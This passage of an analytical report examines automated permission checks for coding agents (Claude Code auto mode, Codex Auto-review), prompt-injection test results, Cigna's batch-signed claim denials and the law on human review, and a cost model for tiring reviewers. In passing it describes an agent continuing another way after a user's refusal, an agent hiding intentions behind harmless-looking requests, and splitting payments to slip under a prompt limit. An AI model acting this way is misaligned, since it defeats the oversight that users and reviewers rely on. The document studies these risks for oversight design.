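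The 89% is hard to interpret alone, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check or the testers blocked in the same study. The 0.4% from March suggests that the check blocks little legitimate work, but it comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's employees. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but some of those blocks may have been false alarms.

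The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous". In March, the check had missed more of the real cases, many of which depended on what the user had agreed to. One planted command per person is enough to estimate an average over 1,053 people, but not to determine whether a few testers catch most dangers or everyone catches some.

These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because developers on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check. The result is good evidence that a stream of command prompts gives little protection from obvious dangers, but much weaker evidence that an automated check is better than a careful developer who knows the project. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and in August it still recommended personal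 review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic cites this contrast to argue that people scrutinise other requests more closely than permission prompts. This may be because plans come less often, but the rejection rates alone don't show this.

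A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so a user who wanted to keep the old login page can see at once that the agent would replace it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that products usually show a command for approval as a single line of code and reserve more informative displays, such as a summary of proposed changes, for file edits and plans.

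Users also often reject a plan to ask for a better one, and they lose little by doing so because the work hasn't started, whereas rejecting a command interrupts work already under way. Plans may also deserve rejection more often. If users dislike something in 39 of every 100 plans but only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, careful users would produce a similar gap between the two rejection rates.

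The 39% therefore shows that people are willing to say no to an agent, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan. Researchers could test this by putting the same harmful action in a plan for some users and in a command prompt for others, while varying how often each group is asked for approval. That would separate the effect of format from the effect of frequency. Without such a test, the best argument for reviewing plans is that users can judge whether a plan matches what they wanted.

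An agent can run the wrong commands even when its plan is good. For example, it can follow an approved plan to "remove unused files" and delete the wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers treated a plan as a faithful description of what the agent would do. Plan review can reduce the number of decisions a person has to make, but the individual commands still need a separate check.

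### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. A severity rating of 7 or more out of 10 meant serious damage, such as deleting records from a live database.

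Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison involves real work, unlike the tester study, but it is observational. Users chose their own mode, and developers working on live systems may have followed Anthropic's advice to approve changes to those systems by hand. These developers' mistakes would be more serious on average, whichever mode they used.

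The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, so auto mode would have more harmful flagged sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind its figures, so the figures can't show which mode causes more harm per session. They are consistent with auto mode being safer, but the tester study is stronger evidence.

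### When the system still calls a person

When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. This usually doesn't interrupt anybody, so a false alarm normally means the agent has to try again, not that the user has to deal with it. This is an important difference from the refund shop, where every alarm goes to the clerk.

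The agent can still ask the user for permission. The software returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the agent stops instead.

Three blocks in a row are more informative than a total of 20. If the check had an independent 0.4% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless action, it would block three particular harmless actions in a row only about once in 16 million times. But agents often try similar actions after a block, so one misunderstanding can easily produce three blocks. Three in a row therefore probably means that the agent is persisting with something risky or that the check is wrong about a whole type of legitimate work. Either is worth a person's time. At the same false-alarm rate, a long session would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions on average, even if nothing had gone wrong.

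Neither limit helps when the check allows a dangerous action. The count rises only when the check blocks something, so nobody gets a prompt. To find out how often the check allows dangerous actions, Anthropic or its customers would need to review a random sample of allowed actions.

When interrupts are rare, the person interrupted may also not have been following the work. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A developer whose agent has worked alone for two hours may return to unfamiliar changes and a prompt about a command they have never seen.

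Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents push people out of oversight in this way. They also consider the objection that users will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise partway through a longer plan. That difference is real, but theirs is a position paper, and most of its evidence about fading skills comes from other uses of automation and AI. The tester study shows that people missed dangerous commands, but it does not show that using agents had made them less able to recognise one.

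Returning to ordinary manual approvals after three blocked actions seems a poor response, because it gives the user more of the prompts that testers failed to read. A better interrupt would explain what the agent was trying to do, show the three blocked actions together and ask the user whether to change the goal, allow one action or stop.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar check for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, and Auto-review examines only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.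 Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three, so Auto-review reduced interruptions 240-fold in this example. OpenAI puts the general reduction at roughly 200-fold.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
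| Ordinary actions refused | 0.4% of 10,000 actions | 0.9% of requests beyond the sandbox |
| Consecutive blocks before it halts | 3 | 3 |
| Other limit | 20 blocks in a session | 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What happens then | Manual approvals return | The agent's turn ends |

The error rates come from different tests, so they don't show which check is better. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. To measure ordinary refusals, they used requests that users had already approved. If some users had approved dangerous requests without reading them, correctly refusing those requests would count against Auto-review.

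OpenAI's *Auto-review* bases its second limit on recent refusals instead of a running total. A session with an occasional false alarm could continue for days without reaching this limit, while an agent that kept making risky requests would soon reach it. Reaching it is therefore a better sign of trouble than 20 blocks over any length of time. A user can use a special command to allow one retry of the exact action that was refused, but Auto-review can refuse it again. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox, which reduces false alarms without making the check less strict.

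Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products with hidden instructions that tried to make the agents do something harmful. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference comes from the models, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. Auto-review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, whereas auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

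Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't stop an agent from damaging files inside the sandbox. It might also approve a harmless-looking request from an agent hiding its intentions.

Both companies have since made automated checks easier to use. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. By December 2026, Anthropic listed auto mode as the built-in default for Claude Code in terminals and the VS Code editor. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, describes an option introduced in August that hands approvals to Auto-review with a single command. Another post on the blog, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), reports that newer versions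 block access to a file when the sandbox can't determine whether its rules allow that access.

### How developers supervise their agents

Independent studies suggest that permission prompts are only one of several ways developers supervise an agent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. The table shows the responses of those 107, who could choose more than one answer.

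| What they reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain more access more carefully | 76.6% |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Skim permission requests | 33.6% |
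| Have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Approve requests by default | 20.6% |

These answers are self-reported. In the same survey, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the testers catching 13.6% of dangerous commands. The respondents were volunteers and may have been unusually interested in the subject, but people may also overestimate how carefully they read.

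The interviews explain some of the lapses. One developer cared about permissions at first but stopped after seeing many similar requests. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, expected to read nothing and only test the result. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals. Someone who clicked "allow" 40 times may have been tired or in a hurry, and may not want the agent to act without asking in future.

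Asking people to decide in advance may not help either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. The experiment compared approval of each action, automated review, and standing rules that participants wrote beforehand. According to Salerno and colleagues, the standing rules stopped less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", then explicitly approved most of the overreach when prompted. This supports Anthropic's finding that runtime approval is unreliable, though the simulation also lacked real consequences.

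Interrupting an agent differs from answering its prompts because the user decides when to look. Anthropic has reported that experienced Claude Code users both approve actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often than new users do. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs that the work is going wrong. The pattern doesn't prove that their oversight is better, because experienced users may give agents longer or harder tasks, which offer more reasons to interrupt, and some interruptions only add a new request.

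Interrupting an agent works best for problems that develop slowly. A developer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but can't react in time to a command that deletes a folder in less than a second. Interruption also depends on someone watching, which is less likely when the agent works overnight. A system that relies on interruption therefore still needs to block irreversible actions or ask about them first.

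A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest separating "don't do this" from "don't try to achieve this in any way". A user who refuses access to a password file may want the agent to complete the task without a password or to abandon the task.

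### Prompts about effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a prompt from Codex among its examples of uninformative prompts. Codex had wrapped a simple text replacement in several lines of code, so the user had to interpret the code to decide whether to allow a change to one file. The prompt also offered to stop asking about all commands of that type. Accepting that offer would have let the agent change any file the command could reach.

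The researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that asks the user about effects rather than commands. It lets the agent work on a provisional version of the files and shows the user all the changes at the end to accept or discard. It interrupts earlier only for actions that discarding changes can't undo, such as reading a private key. The prompt then names the file and asks whether the agent may read it, whichever command the agent used.

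In 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed about the same share of tasks either way. In 11 other tasks, a normal-looking command secretly damaged files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, but they remained provisional, so a user could still have rejected them.

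These results are promising, but the projects in the 11 damaging tasks had at most 41 lines of code, and a program answered the prompts in place of users. The tests show that YoloFS can reduce interruptions and keep damage reversible, but not that people would notice one harmful change in a long list at the end of the day. Poor review was also not the only cause of the reported harm. The agent's software contributed to harm in 218 of the 290 reports and the model in 168, with some reports counted under both.

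*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes an automated check that runs each command first and then judges what it did to the workspace. The paper's tests paired dangerous tasks with safe ones that used the same request and command but a harmless tool, so the text of the command alone couldn't distinguish them. The check blocked 1% of the safe versions. This approach needs somewhere to run the command without lasting consequences, so it suits file changes better than payments or emails.

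Asking about effects also makes it easier to decide which prompts to keep. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue. The best policy changed with the assumptions, and fewer prompts helped only if the important ones remained. One payment rule in the simulation had no limit on the total, so an agent could split a large payment into small ones without triggering a prompt. A limit on the combined amount stopped this completely. The refund shop would have the same gap if its agent asked the clerk only about refunds over £200, because it could pay one customer £50 ten times in a day without asking.

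## Bulk-signed insurance denials and the law on human review

A developer who approves a command without reading it mostly risks their own work, but when an insurance company's doctor signs a denial without reading it, the patient gets the bill. Some laws therefore entitle people to a human decision, and an organisation that reviews only exceptions may break these laws.

### How Cigna denied claims in batches

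In March 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described how the health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Typically a nurse screens the claim, then a doctor known as a medical director decides. Former executives said processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims.

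Cigna's PxDx system made small claims inexpensive to deny. Cigna listed tests and procedures with the diagnoses it accepted for each, and software compared the codes on a doctor's bill with that list. If the codes didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director. Former employees said medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

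Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in bulk over two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds for each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor, and the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

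Cigna objects to this account. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and a doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna (2023) also said that the software was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) repeated that PxDx is not an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

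PxDx was already a form of exception-based review, because it paid matching claims automatically and sent the rest to a doctor to sign. If the 94% applies to the same two months, the software checked about five million claims and paid 4.7 million of them.

### What 1.2 seconds can show

At 240 words a minute, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds, which isn't enough time to read a coverage policy, let alone a medical history. A doctor who signed 99 claims instantly and spent two minutes on the hundredth would also average 1.2 seconds, but 99 of the 100 patients would still have had no individual review. If the 1.2-second average is right, it is strong evidence of ritual review.

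Cigna's lawyers called the figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. The lawyers said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

Time per case is much weaker evidence of whether the denials were wrong. If a patient's plan doesn't cover a chemical peel for a particular diagnosis, the denial is correct whether the doctor spends one second on it or ten minutes. The second Cigna doctor to consider van Terheyden's claim gave a specific reason, so presumably spent longer on it, but still reached the wrong answer. To measure the error rate, Cigna or a regulator would need to have independent doctors judge a random sample of denials using the full records.

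Appeals are a poor substitute because so few people make them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial. According to ProPublica, a member of Congress who wrote to Cigna cited a reversal rate of about 80% for refusals of prior authorisation, which is permission before treatment. If that rate also applied to PxDx appeals, patients would win 12,000 of the 15,000 appeals expected from 300,000 denials. Nobody would have checked the other 285,000 denials, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 4% to 99%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some with equally strong cases will pay a small bill to avoid the trouble.

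### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California separated the question of who had made the decisions from whether Cigna owed anybody money. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

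The judge let some of the patients continue with two other legal claims. One was that Cigna had broken its duty to follow their plans, which promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The other relied on a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions, because they approved or denied the insurance claims. The judge replied that the plan's wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee the algorithm.

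At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so his ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Three of the six patients lost the right to challenge PxDx because Cigna provided evidence that the system had not handled their claims.

In August 2026, both sides in the case filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), asking the court to let them question Cigna's last corporate witness in mid-October and to make 29 October the deadline for the patients' request to sue on behalf of a wider class. Written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by the time of the filing. Many of the same documents and witnesses are being used in a similar lawsuit in Connecticut.

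### When a signature counts as a human decision

In the European Union, a system like PxDx would have to comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, where necessity for a contract isn't enough.

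An organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone sign its automated decisions. The guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 require human oversight of such decisions to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would almost certainly fail that test.

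The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could go unprotected, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

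The judgment matters for exception-based review because sending a case to a person doesn't settle who made the decision. If a refund clerk followed an outside company's fraud score almost every time, that company might be making automated decisions under Article 22. But the court didn't specify what percentage counts as "strongly", and reviewers may agree with a good score because they have checked it. Under *Guidance on AI and data protection*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Results from planted test cases would help an organisation show this more than a high approval rate, which is not evidence of genuine assessment.

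Britain has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act allows most solely automated decisions, provided people are told about them and can comment, contest them and obtain human intervention. A British lender can therefore reject loan applications automatically and offer a human review afterwards. A health insurer has less freedom, because the Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

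### Review on request and review of every case

A right to request human review is much weaker than a duty to review every case, because the decision stands unless the person notices it, understands that they can object and thinks objecting is worth the effort. PxDx already allowed appeals, but if Cigna's estimate was right, 95% of denials would never have received a second look.

An older California rule, which the patients relied on in court, allows only qualified professionals to deny or modify care for medical reasons. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, added that AI, algorithms and other software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any "software tool", so it would not matter whether PxDx counts as an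 algorithm.

| | What software may do alone | When a person must review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Make significant decisions only under an exception | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| UK Act of 2025 | Make most significant decisions, with tighter limits for health data | On request |
| California, medical necessity | Approve care, on the usual reading | Before every denial, delay or modification |

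Under a law like California's, an insurer may limit human review to exceptions if it treats every decision the law covers as an exception. It may not let software deny the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a doctor. It may let software pay claims. One sentence of SB 1120 reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a professional, which could include approvals if read alone, but that sentence refers back to the older rule about denials. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, isn't limited to unfavourable decisions, so an automatic approval with significant effects may still need to fit one of the article's legal exceptions.

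### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or set health insurance premiums. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it is malfunctioning
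- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review describes the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so an organisation can't wait until December 2027 to make its human reviews meaningful.

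Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. A reviewer who knows about the bias may still have only a few seconds for each case, and baggage screeners and radiologists miss rare targets despite their training. To make oversight effective, an organisation would have to measure whether reviewers catch errors, because a training certificate isn't evidence that they do.

The AI Act might not cover a system like PxDx in Europe. Its high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for health insurance but doesn't expressly mention private insurers' decisions on claims. The Act also excludes simple software that only follows rules written by people, which is roughly how Cigna describes PxDx. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't have these gaps because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

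### Whether official guidance allows review by exception

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, but it does require individual checks for one use. When a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The absence of a similar rule for other high-risk systems suggests that their overseers may review selected cases. The European Commission's expert group on AI had already taken this view in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), writing that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

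Data protection guidance is stricter because it concerns the individual decision. If a bank refuses 9,900 loans automatically, having someone carefully review another 100 doesn't turn those refusals into human decisions. Official guidance therefore permits review by exception for supervising a system, but not as a substitute for the human decision the law promises each person.

### Does human review protect people or the system?

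Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people for tasks that, according to research, people do badly, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The rules make a flawed system look safe. An agency can adopt it because a person is in charge, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

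Green's argument was about public bodies, but it also fits PxDx well. Patients received letters signed by a doctor, which implied a medical judgment. Telling them "our software did not find this diagnosis on its list" would have been more honest and might have prompted more appeals.

One argument for individual review is that a doctor who reads the file can notice a circumstance that nobody thought of when writing a general rule. The PxDx list couldn't account for van Terheyden's bone pain, and two former Cigna doctors said that claims marked for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. Individual review also makes a named person answerable to the patient for the reasons behind a denial. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that state law requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible in evaluating each case, which would be difficult if they rubber-stamped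 the software's output.

Green's evidence is a good reason to reject nominal review, but it doesn't rule out that a doctor with the full record, enough time and no pressure to agree would do better than the list. An outside doctor with van Terheyden's record reached the right answer, but the first Cigna doctor to consider his appeal did not. A requirement for human review should therefore also cover the reviewer's independence and results.

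### A full review of every denial

An insurer could keep automatic approvals and have a doctor give every proposed denial a full review, reading the relevant record and deciding whether to pay. The table shows the estimated work over two months, based on Cigna's reported 300,000 denials and the rough figure of five million claims checked. The estimates assume ten minutes per full review and 300 working hours per doctor.

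| Arrangement | Cases a doctor handles | Hours | Full-time doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch signing at 1.2 seconds each | 300,000 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Full review on appeal only (5%) | 15,000 | 2,500 | 8 |
| Full review of every denial | 300,000 | 50,000 | 167 |
| Full review of every claim | 5,000,000 | 833,000 | 2,778 |

The asymmetric design needs 6% as much work as a full review of every claim, but 500 times as much as batch signing. It would need 83 doctors if each review took five minutes, and 333 if each took 20. The insurer couldn't cap reviews at the number its staff can handle, a practice bank supervisors already reject for money-laundering alerts. If it had too few doctors, it would have to hire more or pay the remaining claims.

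A duty of full review discourages small denials, including correct ones, because a review can cost more than the denial saves. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a test of the nervous system to PxDx would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a full review cost $200, reviewing them all would cost $3.6 million, and Cigna would do better to pay for every test, as it had before. At $50 per review, Cigna would still save about $1.5 million. Cigna says that savings from PxDx go to its clients and their members, so they would bear some of the cost of full review.

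The insurer could also ask for a missing diagnosis code before it proposed a denial. If that resolved half the mismatches, 83 doctors could review the rest at ten minutes each. In California, it would need to make sure the request didn't count as software delaying care.

Even with ten minutes per claim, the doctors would face the low-prevalence effect. Suppose 5% of the 300,000 proposed denials are wrong. A doctor reviewing 45 a day would then see about two that the insurer should pay. If doctors missed 30% of those, as people did with the rarest targets in the baggage experiment, 4,500 wrong denials would still go out every two months, even though a doctor had actually reviewed each one. The insurer should therefore plant some payable claims among the proposed denials to see whether doctors catch them. When doctors keep overturning denials for the same diagnosis, the insurer should add that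 diagnosis to the list, which would address Green's concern about leaving a faulty system in place.

Nobody would otherwise review the 4.7 million automatic payments, so the insurer would also need to check a random sample of them. A wrong payment for a vitamin D test wastes a few hundred dollars at most. But wrongly approving a risky operation or an addictive drug could hurt the patient, so an insurer shouldn't approve those automatically just because the law requires a doctor's review only for denials.

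## Calculating how much to send to a reviewer who tires

Most organisations can choose how many cases to send to a reviewer, though an insurer can't choose how many denials its doctors see where the law requires a person to review every one. A cost calculation can help with the choice. It needs four numbers: the chance that a case is wrong, the loss if nobody stops it, the cost of a review, and the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The last is the hardest to estimate because it may fall as the reviewer gets more cases.

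### The threshold for a reviewer who never tires

Suppose a review costs the refund shop £5 in staff time and delay, and each wrong refund it pays loses £400. The clerk catches 90% of the wrong refunds they see, no matter how many cases they get. (All of these figures are invented.) If a refund has a probability p of being wrong, sending it to the clerk saves p × 0.9 × £400 on average. That is more than £5 if p is above 5 ÷ 360, or 1.4%. In general, the system should interrupt the reviewer when

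p > c ÷ (q × L)

where c is the cost of a review, q is the reviewer's catch rate and L is the loss that a catch avoids.

At this threshold, the clerk would find about 70 correct refunds for every wrong one. Reviewing them is still worthwhile because one error costs as much as 80 reviews.

The threshold depends on the loss. If the shop would lose the whole amount, the threshold is 56% for a £10 refund and 0.1% for a £5,000 one. A cut-off on a risk score that ignores the amount would apply the same threshold to both. The shop would do better to multiply the probability by the loss and send the reviewer every refund where the result is above £5.56, which is the £5 review cost divided by 0.9.

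If the clerk also rejects 2% of correct refunds, and each rejection costs £50 in lost goodwill, the threshold rises from 1.4% to 1.7%.

This rule is a version of the *reject option*, which lets a classifier decline to decide a case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based version to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Chow gave each rejection a fixed cost and looked for the rule that minimizes expected cost. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the classifier should reject a case when its best answer has a chance of being wrong above c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes this out for two classes. With c at 0.2, the classifier answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and otherwise rejects the case.

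If the clerk caught every error, the shop's threshold would be £5 ÷ £400, or 1.25%. This is Chow's rule, with the review cost expressed as a share of the loss. Reviews are worth less if the clerk misses some errors, so we divide by the catch rate, which raises the threshold to 1.4%.

The rule applies to each additional case, so the shop should compare the threshold with the share of added cases that are wrong, not with the trigger's average precision. The broad trigger's precision is 8%, but that average includes the obvious cases that the strict trigger also catches. Switching from the strict trigger to the broad one adds 457 interrupts, of which only ten (2.2%) are for wrong refunds, though that is still above the 1.4% threshold. A clerk who never tired would catch nine of the ten, which would save £3,600 for £2,285 of extra reviews.

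Even the 2.2% is an average, and the last few cases added will be less risky than that. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals the rejection threshold. With a threshold of 1.4%, sending another 100 cases from just below it would therefore show the clerk only one or two more errors.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. To turn a risk score, such as 60 out of 100, into a probability, the shop would have to group past refunds by score and work out what share of each group was wrong. It can do this easily for refunds the clerk has reviewed,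 but for the rest it needs audits.

### What one more case takes from the others

Now suppose that the clerk's catch rate falls as the queue grows. The shop ranks its refunds by risk and sends the n riskiest to the clerk each day. If E of those are wrong and the clerk catches a share q of them, the daily value of review is

L × q × E − c × n

Sending one more refund has three effects. The shop pays c for another review. It gains p × q × L on average from the chance of catching an error in the new refund. But if the extra work lowers the clerk's catch rate by a small amount d, the clerk will also miss d × E more of the wrong refunds already in the queue, which costs d × E × L. The new refund is worth sending only if the gain exceeds both costs. Dividing everything by q × L gives

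p > c ÷ (q × L) + (d × E) ÷ q

The last part is the *fatigue term*. Suppose each interrupt beyond the first 85 lowers the catch rate by 0.05 percentage points. With 35 wrong refunds in the queue and a catch rate of 90%, the fatigue term is 0.0005 × 35 ÷ 0.9, or 1.9%. This raises the threshold from 1.4% to 3.3%. The average refund that the broad trigger adds has a 2.2% chance of being wrong, so it is no longer worth sending.

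The fatigue term doesn't depend on the loss L. If every wrong refund cost ten times as much, the first part of the threshold would fall from 1.4% to 0.14%, but the fatigue term would still be 1.9%. Reviewing an extra case might help the clerk catch an expensive error, but it also makes them more likely to miss another that is just as expensive. High stakes are therefore a weaker reason than they seem to send more cases to a reviewer who is already tiring.

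The term also grows with the number of real errors in the queue. A good trigger puts more of them there, so the shop has more to lose by diluting the queue.

### The refund queue with a tiring clerk

Even if the shop doesn't know how quickly its clerk tires, it can calculate how accurate the clerk would have to remain for the broad trigger to be worth using. With the strict trigger, the clerk catches 90% of 35 wrong refunds, or 31.5 a day on average. The broad trigger's queue of 542 contains 45 wrong refunds, so the clerk would catch more of them only if the catch rate stayed above 70%. The rate would have to stay above 83% to cover the cost of the extra reviews as well.

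The table adds two triggers between the strict trigger and the broad one. The catch rate is 90% at 85 interrupts and falls by 0.05 points with each additional interrupt.

| Interrupts a day | 85 | 150 | 300 | 542 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds among them | 35 | 39 | 43 | 45 |
| Share of the added cases that are wrong | – | 6.2% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Clerk's catch rate | 90% | 87% | 79% | 67% |
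| Wrong refunds caught | 31.5 | 33.8 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| Daily value of review | £12,200 | £12,800 | £12,100 | £9,400 |
| Daily value if the catch rate stayed at 90% | £12,200 | £13,300 | £14,000 | £13,500 |

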